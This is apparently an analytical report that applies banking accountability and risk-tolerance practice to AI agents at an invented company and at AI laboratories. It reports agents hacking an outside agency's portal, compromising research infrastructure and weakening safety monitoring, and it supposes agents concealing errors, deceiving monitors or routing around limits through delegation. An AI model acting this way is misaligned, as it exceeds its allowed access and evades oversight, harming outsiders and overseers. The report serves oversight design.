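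The objection that strict limits push employees towards unapproved agents is weak for payments, because an unapproved agent can't send the company's money without a bank login. It is much stronger for writing, analysis and programming, where an employee needs only a browser and something to paste. For that work, a slightly looser limit on an approved tool may well be safer than a strict one that people avoid by using another tool.

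A slow exception process makes staff more likely to work around the limits. If the payments team has to wait three weeks for an answer about a three-day rush, it will stop asking. The company could promise a decision on routine requests within one working day, and report the average wait and the number of open exceptions to the board. It should also let staff disclose unapproved tools without punishment, at least the first time, because otherwise it is unlikely to learn which jobs its approved agents fail to do. A department that never asks for an exception may have generous limits or may be working around them, and the risk team should find out which.

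## Naming the people who answer for each agent

The invented company's year-end exception names everyone it depends on: the manager who asked for it, the chief risk officer who approved it, and the two clerks who check the payments. Few agents come with such a list. The IT team may grant an agent's login, someone in procurement may choose its model, and another department may use it. If the agent pays the wrong firm, all of them could truthfully say that they did their own part properly. Banks had a similar problem with their executives, and British and Australian regulators eventually made them write down who was responsible for what.

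### Commonwealth Bank's missing owners

In August 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, for reporting more than 53,000 large cash deposits late. Customers had made the deposits at machines, and the bank's software should have reported them automatically. The bank blamed nearly all the late reports on a single coding error in 2012, which it did not notice until 2015.

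The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) appointed a three-person panel to find out how the bank had let this and several other problems build up. The panel reported in 2018 that executives shared responsibility for major risks, so nobody on the executive committee was clearly accountable for them. Committees valued agreement so highly that they were slow to notice and fix problems. Until the lawsuit, senior executives had rarely lost much pay for poor risk management. APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, and did not fully lift the requirement until 2022.

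The deposit machines are an uncomfortable precedent for agents. The software behind them failed unnoticed for almost three years, and several departments each had some reason to think that another was monitoring it. The panel studied only one bank, and did so in hindsight, so its report can't show how often shared responsibility leads to failures.

### The British and Australian rules

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm draws up a responsibilities map to show how the statements fit together. The map is better for finding gaps, because no single manager's statement shows which risks every manager has left unclaimed. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff whose mistakes could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

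If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. They must first prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach. In applying this "reasonable steps" test, regulators consider how long the manager had been in the job and how much time there was to act, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

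Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024, and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Larger firms must file an accountability map, and an accountability statement for each accountable executive. The law lists some of the reasonable steps these executives must take, including proper risk controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. Firms must generally defer at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for at least four years, and reduce that variable pay if the executive breaches these duties. Regulators can also disqualify the executive, though they can't directly fine individuals for such a breach.

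British banks must defer senior managers' bonuses too, but in October 2025 the regulators roughly halved the deferral period, to four years. They are also simplifying the rest of the regime, and they and the government want to halve the burden it places on firms. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to submit changes to their statements and maps. The PRA also extended the senior managers' conduct rules to people who temporarily fill a senior post without its approval.

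On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed a second round of changes, which would end formal certification and let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps. The FCA acknowledged that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. The changes depend on a bill before Parliament and would take effect in the second half of 2027.

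HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents to the government's consultation said the annual certificate had become a formality. A company could easily repeat this mistake by having every agent owner sign a yearly declaration that their agent is under control. Owners would learn more by using that time to test the agent's off switch.

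### TSB's chief information officer

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. SABIS, another company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the system and would run it. The data moved correctly, but the system immediately began failing, which affected every branch and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 British regulators fined it £48.65 million.

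In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. SABIS relied on dozens of other suppliers, and the PRA found that Abarca had not made sure TSB kept reassessing whether SABIS could do the job, even after delays forced TSB to replan the project. Shortly before the move, SABIS said in a letter that it was ready, and the PRA found that Abarca should have obtained better evidence of this. The PRA did not accuse him of causing the technical faults.

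A supplier that announces a more accurate model may well be right on average, but it has never seen the company's invoices. Every new model has to pass a comparison on past invoices, and the agent's owner could keep the results to show that they took reasonable steps.

### Evidence that accountability rules work

The most favourable evidence on the British regime comes from the firms under it. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that about 95% of the firms surveyed for the PRA's 2020 evaluation said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The PRA also found unintended consequences, such as a lack of diversity in recruitment. Lindsay Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* notes that the 120 firms surveyed were less than 10% of those the PRA regulates. The firms were also answering their own supervisor, so they had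 little reason to be critical.

Regulators have penalised few people. From March 2016 to September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The law firm Ashurst counted 45 investigations into individuals that the FCA opened between November 2024 and July 2025, including seven into senior managers, three of them chief executives. In the year to March 2026, fewer than 1% of the FCA's new cases were solely against individuals, according to AML Intelligence. The two findings are compatible because one case can cover a firm and several of its staff.

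The low numbers could mean that managers behave well because they fear a penalty, or that regulators struggle to prove what a reasonable manager would have done. The PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020). Supervisors benefit from knowing whom to call about a problem even if they never fine anyone.

There is better evidence that bankers take less risk when their own money is at stake. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied bankers in nineteenth-century New England who could lose personal wealth if their banks failed. New laws on married women's property shielded part of a household's wealth, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Banks run by the better-protected bankers borrowed more and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The study is about losing money rather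 than being named on a map, so it supports deferred pay more than it supports statements of responsibilities.

### Four roles for each agent

The OCC suggests that a bank's board and senior management identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster. The invented company could divide responsibility for its payments agent among four people:

| Role | Who | What this person answers for |
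|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | Payments manager | The agent's purpose and instructions, the checks on its work, and keeping it within its limits |
| Access approver | Head of finance systems | Every permission the agent's login has, including those it no longer needs |
| Independent reviewer | An analyst on the chief risk officer's staff | Testing the agent before it starts work and after each change |
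| Executive who accepts the remaining risk | Finance director | The company's decision to bear up to $1.5 million a year in losses from the agent |

The payments manager should not grant the agent's access, because extra permissions make the manager's own work easier. The finance director should sign for an amount of money rather than a statement that the risk is "acceptable", since people tend to think harder before signing for $1.5 million. The chief risk officer has to confirm that the amount is within the board's tolerance. They should not accept the risk for the department, because they would later have to judge their own decision.

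Each role needs one named person, not a team, and a deputy who has the same powers and duties while that person is away. If the owner leaves the company, software should stop the agent from sending payments until someone else takes over. The agent that sorts a shared mailbox needs only an owner and someone to approve its access, rather than four people.

### Delegation between agents

Suppose the payments agent gets the wrong account number from the agent that maintains the supplier database, and sends $40,000 to that account. The payments manager may say the payments agent worked as designed, and the database agent's owner may reply that the database agent never sends money.

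The company can avoid this argument by making the owner of the agent that started a task answer for the result, even if other agents helped. The payments manager then answers for the $40,000 and organises its recovery, while the database agent's owner has to explain the wrong number and look for others like it. This gives the payments manager a reason to have bank details checked before payment. The rule works less well if a dozen agents use the same database agent, because a dozen owners can't all monitor it. The database agent's owner should then have a separate limit to meet, such as no more than one wrong account number in 10,000.

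An agent can also get around a limit by delegating. If the payments agent can't change bank details but can tell the database agent to change them, it has in practice a permission that the board's statement forbids. Software should therefore check each request against the permissions of both the agent that started the task and the agent carrying it out.

Some agents start temporary copies of themselves to finish a job faster. These copies should have the same owner as the original and share its cap.

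### Changes by a supplier

When a supplier changes the model, the company can't make the supplier's engineers answer to its board. The company may have a claim under the contract, but software suppliers often cap their liability at about a year's fees. If those fees are $60,000 and the new model sends $400,000 to the wrong accounts, the company would have to recover at least $340,000 from the recipients or bear the loss.

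The payments manager therefore answers for having the independent reviewer test each new version before the agent uses it. The person who negotiates the contract answers for getting advance notice of changes. If the supplier refuses to give notice, the finance director must either accept the risk in writing or find another supplier.

### Blame without the power to stop the agent

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" to describe how people can be blamed for an automated system's failure when they had little control over the system. She was comparing them to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. An agent's owner could easily end up in this position, for example if they are a junior employee who inherited the agent, can't read its logs, and needs another department's permission to turn it off. When the agent fails, the company can discipline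 the owner while the executives who insisted on using the agent escape criticism.

An organisation has good reason to check what owners can do before naming them. An owner needs to be able to halt the agent without anyone's approval, refuse to give it new tools or extra work, and see everything it has done. The owner also needs enough time. A manager who spent an hour a week on each of 40 coding agents would have no time left for other work. One person could still own all 40 if the agents had the same instructions and permissions, because one review would then cover them all.

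The company can test an owner's power by asking them, without warning, to halt the agent on an ordinary working day. If the owner can't, or is afraid of what the sales director will say, the company should give them more authority or name someone more senior.

Even an owner with ample authority over an agent will often act too late to prevent a loss. At full speed, the payments agent can send $100,000 to the wrong accounts in 12 minutes without exceeding its hourly cap. It would be fairer to judge the owner on the checks and limits they arranged beforehand than on what they did in those 12 minutes. If the payments manager asked in writing for hourly checks and the finance director refused to pay for them, the finance director should answer for the losses those checks would have prevented.

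Harsh penalties could also lead owners to hide mistakes. The company should therefore treat concealing a breach as much more serious than having one.

### Pay

The FSB wants boards to use pay to reward people for keeping to the risk appetite and penalise them for departing from it. The invented company could easily do the opposite by accident if it tied the payments manager's bonus to how many invoices the agent pays without a clerk's help, because the manager would then want a higher cap and fewer checks.

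Deferring part of the bonus helps if the company waits long enough for errors to appear. A year is probably enough for the payments agent's manager, because suppliers soon complain about missing money, though they may take longer to report duplicate payments. Faulty code can take longer to cause trouble, so the coding team's manager might wait two years. The four years that regulators require for bankers would probably be too long for either manager.

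The company should base any bonus reduction on failures that someone else can verify, such as missed checks, permissions missing from the inventory, or breaches that an auditor found first. If it reduced the bonus for every reported breach, managers could protect their pay by reporting fewer.

### What auditors should check

Under the FSB's principles, internal auditors assess how well a firm measures its risks and whether staff report breaches. They also consider whether they need outside experts, and many audit departments probably will need them to audit agents.

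Auditors need evidence from outside the department's own records. If they start from the payments team's list of breaches, they can confirm that each one happened, but they won't find any that the team left out. They could instead take 50 complaints from suppliers about wrong payments and look for each one on the list. Comparing the inventory with the logins in use can also reveal agents that nobody has registered.

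They should also repeat the company's own tests of the spending cap and the off switch instead of relying on the reported results. Approval records are worth reading because they can show whether people approved payments too quickly to check them. For example, a clerk who approved 200 payments in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each.

Outside auditors are less likely to be friends with the managers they assess, but the company still chooses and pays them. Their contract should give them direct access to logs and staff, and they should not audit controls they helped design.

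The company also needs to decide what the audit will cover. Under SOC 2, a common American standard for auditing technology suppliers, a Type 1 report assesses whether controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The difference matters because Credit Suisse might well have passed an audit of design alone while Archegos was over its limits.

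### Auditors for AI developers

In September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December they agreed on deadlines, reported in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will introduce internal controls, including some to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways".

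The companies committed to having minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no deadline requires the labs' auditors to finish their work. Nor does any deadline require a company to name an executive who answers for the controls. The companies could therefore end up much like Commonwealth Bank, which had committees and specialist teams but no clear owner for a major risk.

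Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so a developer could hire an auditor in December 2026 and wait more than a year for the first report without missing a deadline under either the Accord or the Illinois law.

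## Setting tolerances inside AI laboratories

The auditors that AI developers have agreed to hire will need a standard to check the developers against. At the invented company, an auditor could start from the board's statement, which is expressed in dollars, customers and hours. An AI laboratory's closest equivalent is its safety framework, a published policy for managing catastrophic risks. In these frameworks, laboratories describe at length what a dangerous model might be able to do, but they rarely say how much harm they would accept.

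AI laboratories need a numerical risk tolerance for their agents at least as much as other companies do, because these agents write most of the laboratories' code, run experiments and help build the models that will replace them.

### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a piece of work from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI shared the work, and a separate Claude model graded how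 automated it was. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the 26% could be too high, but that would not easily explain such a large increase in six months.

METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. According to Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly through AI helping researchers rather than replacing them.

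OpenAI measures how long its agents run. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The heaviest users spent as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

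People can't closely review this much work. At OpenAI's ratio, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would produce 3,100 agent-workdays every day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 65 full-time reviewers, and ten minutes is not long to check eight hours of programming. Reviewing each for half an hour would take about 194. A laboratory therefore has to decide which actions most need a person's attention, and to do that sensibly it needs to know which harms it most wants to avoid.

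### Harm to outsiders and to later models

Most of the $2 million in the invented company's statement is the company's own money, whereas a laboratory's worst accidents would mainly hurt other people. In OpenAI's framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. No laboratory could compensate the victims of a disaster that size.

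Risk capacity is a poor upper limit for a laboratory's risk appetite. Shareholders lose no more in a $500 billion disaster than in one just large enough to bankrupt the firm. The people at risk also have no vote on the board. For example, an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare portal of an Australian agency that had never agreed to bear any risk from OpenAI's research.

An agent's mistakes can also outlast the agent. Suppose an agent preparing training data for the next model includes examples that teach the model to conceal errors. If engineers discover this after three months, the stop time is three months instead of four hours, and many copies of the new model may already be in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also raises the possibility that agents could manipulate the evidence a laboratory uses to judge whether a later model is safe. The laboratory might then lack the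 reliable records it needs to discover the damage.

### Capability thresholds and risk tolerances

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards. A risk tolerance is a limit on expected harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung drew this distinction in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). By then, three leading developers had published policies based on capability thresholds. The three researchers noted that a developer can evaluate a model's capabilities more easily than its risk, which also depends on many factors outside the model.

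Two laboratories can cross the same capability threshold but take very different amounts of risk. In a hypothetical example, both have the same model, which can break into corporate networks, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of entering an outsider's system without permission. The laboratory running ten copies should expect one break-in about every 270 years. The other runs 10,000 copies and should expect almost four a year, which is a thousand times the risk.

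Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggested that developers could use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Risk thresholds can help set limits on agents in the same way. If each copy of an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a break-in on any given day, a laboratory that accepts one break-in every ten years could run about 270 copies. However, nobody could measure that chance directly, and it would change if an engineer gave the agents a faster network connection. Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but a laboratory that uses only them cannot decide how many copies are too many.

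### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each part of the frameworks, and two others reviewed all the scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

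Five of the criteria concern setting a risk tolerance. A company earned marks for stating, at least in words, the most harm of each kind it would accept, for attaching a probability to that harm, and for expressing the tolerance entirely in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability. It also earned marks for consulting the public or regulators and for justifying any departure from the usual tolerances in other industries.

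| Company | States a tolerance in words | Attaches a probability | Uses numbers throughout | All five tolerance criteria | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 20% |

The other seven companies scored between 3% and 9% on tolerances. Even the 10% that OpenAI and Meta each scored for probabilities is generous, because neither company stated a probability. OpenAI earned its marks for putting numbers on severe harm, and Meta for hoping to encourage research on quantifying risk. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but did not specify a tolerance for losing control of its own systems.

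Meta did best by listing catastrophic outcomes that it "must strive to prevent". The list is clearer than a promise to avoid "severe" harm, but it has the same weakness as a zero tolerance for payment errors. No developer can guarantee that an outcome will never happen, and the list doesn't specify what probability of each outcome Meta would accept.

A company that matched the best laboratory on each tolerance criterion would still have scored only 23%. Doing the same for governance, which covers matters such as board committees and audits, would have given a score of 75%. Laboratories can therefore improve their governance by copying one another, but none has set a good tolerance that the others could copy.

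The scores measure what a company wrote, so a laboratory with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by SaferAI's researchers, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A company also gains points for publishing a probability, even one it can't check. Still, the zeros don't depend on fine judgements by the scorers, because anyone can read the frameworks and see that the probabilities are missing.

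Some laboratories have changed their frameworks. In August 2025 xAI replaced many instances of "would" with "may" in its framework, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and removed capability thresholds that had appeared in an earlier draft. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks. The draft was not binding, but removing the thresholds took away a standard that outsiders could have used to assess Grok 4.

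Google DeepMind's revision removed some numbers too. The company had defined one danger level as AI research substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no published reasons for these changes. Anthropic has published five versions of its policy since February 2026, so its 2025 scores are for a version it no longer uses.

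### What the European code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets firmer requirements for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Signatories must explain how they decide whether each "systemic" risk is acceptable. For four of these risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control), they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must describe capabilities the current model has not reached. Signatories must explain why using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they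 must take further measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess it again.

The code thus requires capability thresholds but makes risk estimates optional, and the developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable. A laboratory could probably comply without estimating a single probability. The duty to justify the tiers is more promising, because a regulator can ask why the developer set a tier at a particular level, and one of the few good answers is that the expected harm would exceed a specified amount.

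California's SB 53 gives laboratories a reason to keep their risk tolerances vague. It requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating the framework. It is much harder to fine a developer for failing to "consider appropriate measures" than for exceeding a numerical limit.

### Rules for the laboratories' own agents

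One threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on both how a laboratory uses its models and what the models can do. An AI system reaches it if people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is at least moderately capable of acting on its own and of subterfuge. Anthropic recommends that developers in this position restrict and monitor agents internally and review their code. Anthropic itself promises to describe its monitoring and the level of risk in reports every three to six months. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI examine the logs. The policy sets no numerical limit on what an internal agent may access or do unsupervised.

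Anthropic has published some results of its monitoring. In August its software examined more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. IT之家 reports that a separate system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 are sent to people.

These figures are useful, but a board couldn't compare them with a tolerance, because they don't include the dangerous actions the software missed. Suppose 10,000 of the blocked actions were truly dangerous. If the software catches 99% of dangerous actions, about 100 got through, and if it catches 90%, about 1,100 did, but the number of blocked actions would be the same in both cases.

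According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework has a "critical" threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI commits to halt development at critical thresholds until it has adequate safeguards. The framework lists conditions that safeguards should meet for misaligned models, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, but the conditions are not measurable.

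OpenAI's conduct last summer is more informative than its framework. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power used for this kind of research on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

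That may have been a good outcome if the other models were less dangerous. It also shows how quickly work can shift to other models when one is limited. A laboratory that wants to limit its total risk needs one limit covering all its models, much as the invented company's ten payments agents need a common cap.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also has levels for "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to scheme towards a goal, but it calls them exploratory and sets no criteria for how much of this risk to accept. The previous version named three councils that might review decisions, while this one mentions only an "appropriate governance function", so an engineer worried about an agent's access could not use it to find out whom to tell.

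### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under this policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

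Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

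In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some have concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

The timing of the change supports the critics' case. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research would have triggered extra requirements. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. The new policy has no threshold for entry-level research. Its threshold for automated research is met only if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic may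 have had good reasons for the change, and the threshold on misaligned systems covers some of the same dangers. But a bank that raised a limit just as it became hard to show compliance would face awkward questions from its supervisor.

Anthropic has since twice revised its definition of a doubling. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing overall, even if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR looked at well-specified tasks and the policy concerns capabilities as a whole. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the wording of the definition matters. Anthropic publishes its changes and the reasons for them, which is more than xAI did. It could also report its progress under both the old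 and new definitions for a few months, as a company should when it changes how it measures a risk.

The old commitment was also weaker than some critics imply. The May 2025 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had developed the same dangerous capabilities. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. It also remains free to pause at other times, but has not committed to doing so.

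The main disagreement is about how one developer's pause would affect the others. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 4.9% a year, and if one pauses, it falls to about 3.9%. Each developer can truthfully say that the other four pose most of the danger, but if all five reason this way, none of them will pause. A pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the combined risk from the other four by more than about one percentage point. That could happen if the developer that paused had been producing safety research that the others relied on. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this effect, and its critics can't measure it either.

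The argument about competitors is much weaker for limits on a laboratory's own agents. If Anthropic stops its agents from editing their own logs, outsiders are safer whatever its competitors do, and the rule is far less of a burden than a long pause. OpenAI's two-week pause also suggests that a laboratory can stop some training, at least briefly, even if its competitors do not.

### A statement for an invented laboratory

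The board of a fictional laboratory might adopt this statement, in which all the figures are illustrations:

> This statement covers every agent the laboratory runs, including agents in tests and training. We accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that our agents cause 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage outside the laboratory. Agents must not enter another organisation's systems without its permission, and doing so is a breach even if it causes no damage. No agent may alter its own monitoring, delete its records, or give final approval to the training or safety tests of a later model. These tolerances apply whatever our competitors do. We will consult outside experts and publish our reasons before raising any of them. We will review this statement by 30 June 2027, and before any new model starts work on its successor.

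The ban on altering monitoring is a practical precaution, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

A laboratory could not confirm from experience that its yearly chance of catastrophe is within the 1 in 10,000 its board accepts. By the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The laboratory could instead estimate the probability of each step that leads to one. Suppose there is a 10% chance a year that an agent seriously attempts something catastrophic, a 1% chance that the attempt gets past the technical barriers, and a 10% chance that nobody then stops it in time. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000. But an agent clever enough to defeat the barriers may also be able to deceive the people watching it. If such an agent always deceived them, the chance would be 1 in 1,000, ten times what the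 board accepts. The laboratory should therefore put more effort into testing whether its safeguards fail together than into refining each estimate.

Three limits could apply parts of the statement to daily work:

| What the laboratory limits | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to outside systems | Approved addresses only | Software blocks the connection, and suspends the agent after three attempts in an hour |
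| Agents' changes to a later model's training | 200 a day for all agents together, each with a person's approval | Software holds further changes until the next day |
| Planted harmful actions that the monitoring misses | 4 out of 181 a week | Agents can read but not change anything until the monitoring passes a new test |

The figure of 200 changes is based on ten reviewers each checking 20 changes at 20 minutes per change, which takes most of a working day. Researchers will complain about the queue. The laboratory could hire more reviewers, but it should not let each reviewer approve 60 changes a day.

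The limit of four misses in 181 planted actions comes from the same kind of calculation as the test of the payments agent. Monitoring that catches only 95% of harmful actions has about a 5% chance of passing, while monitoring that catches 99% passes about 96% of the time. Planting 59 actions and allowing no misses would be just as strict on the 95% monitoring, but the 99% monitoring would then fail in almost half of all weeks.

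Planted actions may be easier to spot than anything a deceptive agent would try. The people who write them should therefore not work on the monitoring team, and the laboratory should add every real incident, including those at other laboratories, to its collection of planted actions.

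## Judging whether the limits work and whether finance's experience transfers

The invented company and the invented laboratory both borrowed their methods from finance. This makes sense only if the methods reduced harm in finance and an AI agent resembles a trading desk closely enough for them to work again. Banks with strong risk functions seem to have had smaller losses. There is much less evidence about risk appetite statements, and some of it is discouraging.

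### Banks with stronger risk functions

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. It scored the strength of each company's risk function every year from 1994 to 2009, mostly from public filings. Four of the six parts of the score concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with finance experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

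The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average was 4.7%. When a company's score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. For a company with average tail risk, shares would fall by about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%, a useful but not dramatic improvement.

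Companies with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, but that result disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more flexibly for company size.

A strong risk function may not have caused any of this, because a cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences in culture as the explanation. But a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare may strengthen its risk function and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. Further tests suggested that such changes in caution could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

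### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created conditions closer to an experiment by requiring listed American bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They measured how risk changed at banks that had to add a risk committee or a risk officer, and subtracted the change at banks that already had them. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a calmer economy. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither method showed that committees or risk officers reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that risk officers increased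 it.

Risk fell considerably after the law passed. Someone who looked only at the banks that appointed new risk officers, before and after, could easily have credited the officers with the fall.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues think their result is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because they measured whether a bank had a risk officer, not how much influence the officer had. They counted anyone with "risk" in their title as a risk officer, and could not tell from published biographies whether committee members understood risk management. Their study also can't rule out a small benefit, or a larger one at banks far above the thresholds, but it is good evidence that a company should not expect much from an appointment alone. Banks did write more about risk, with the word appearing 170 times in the average annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

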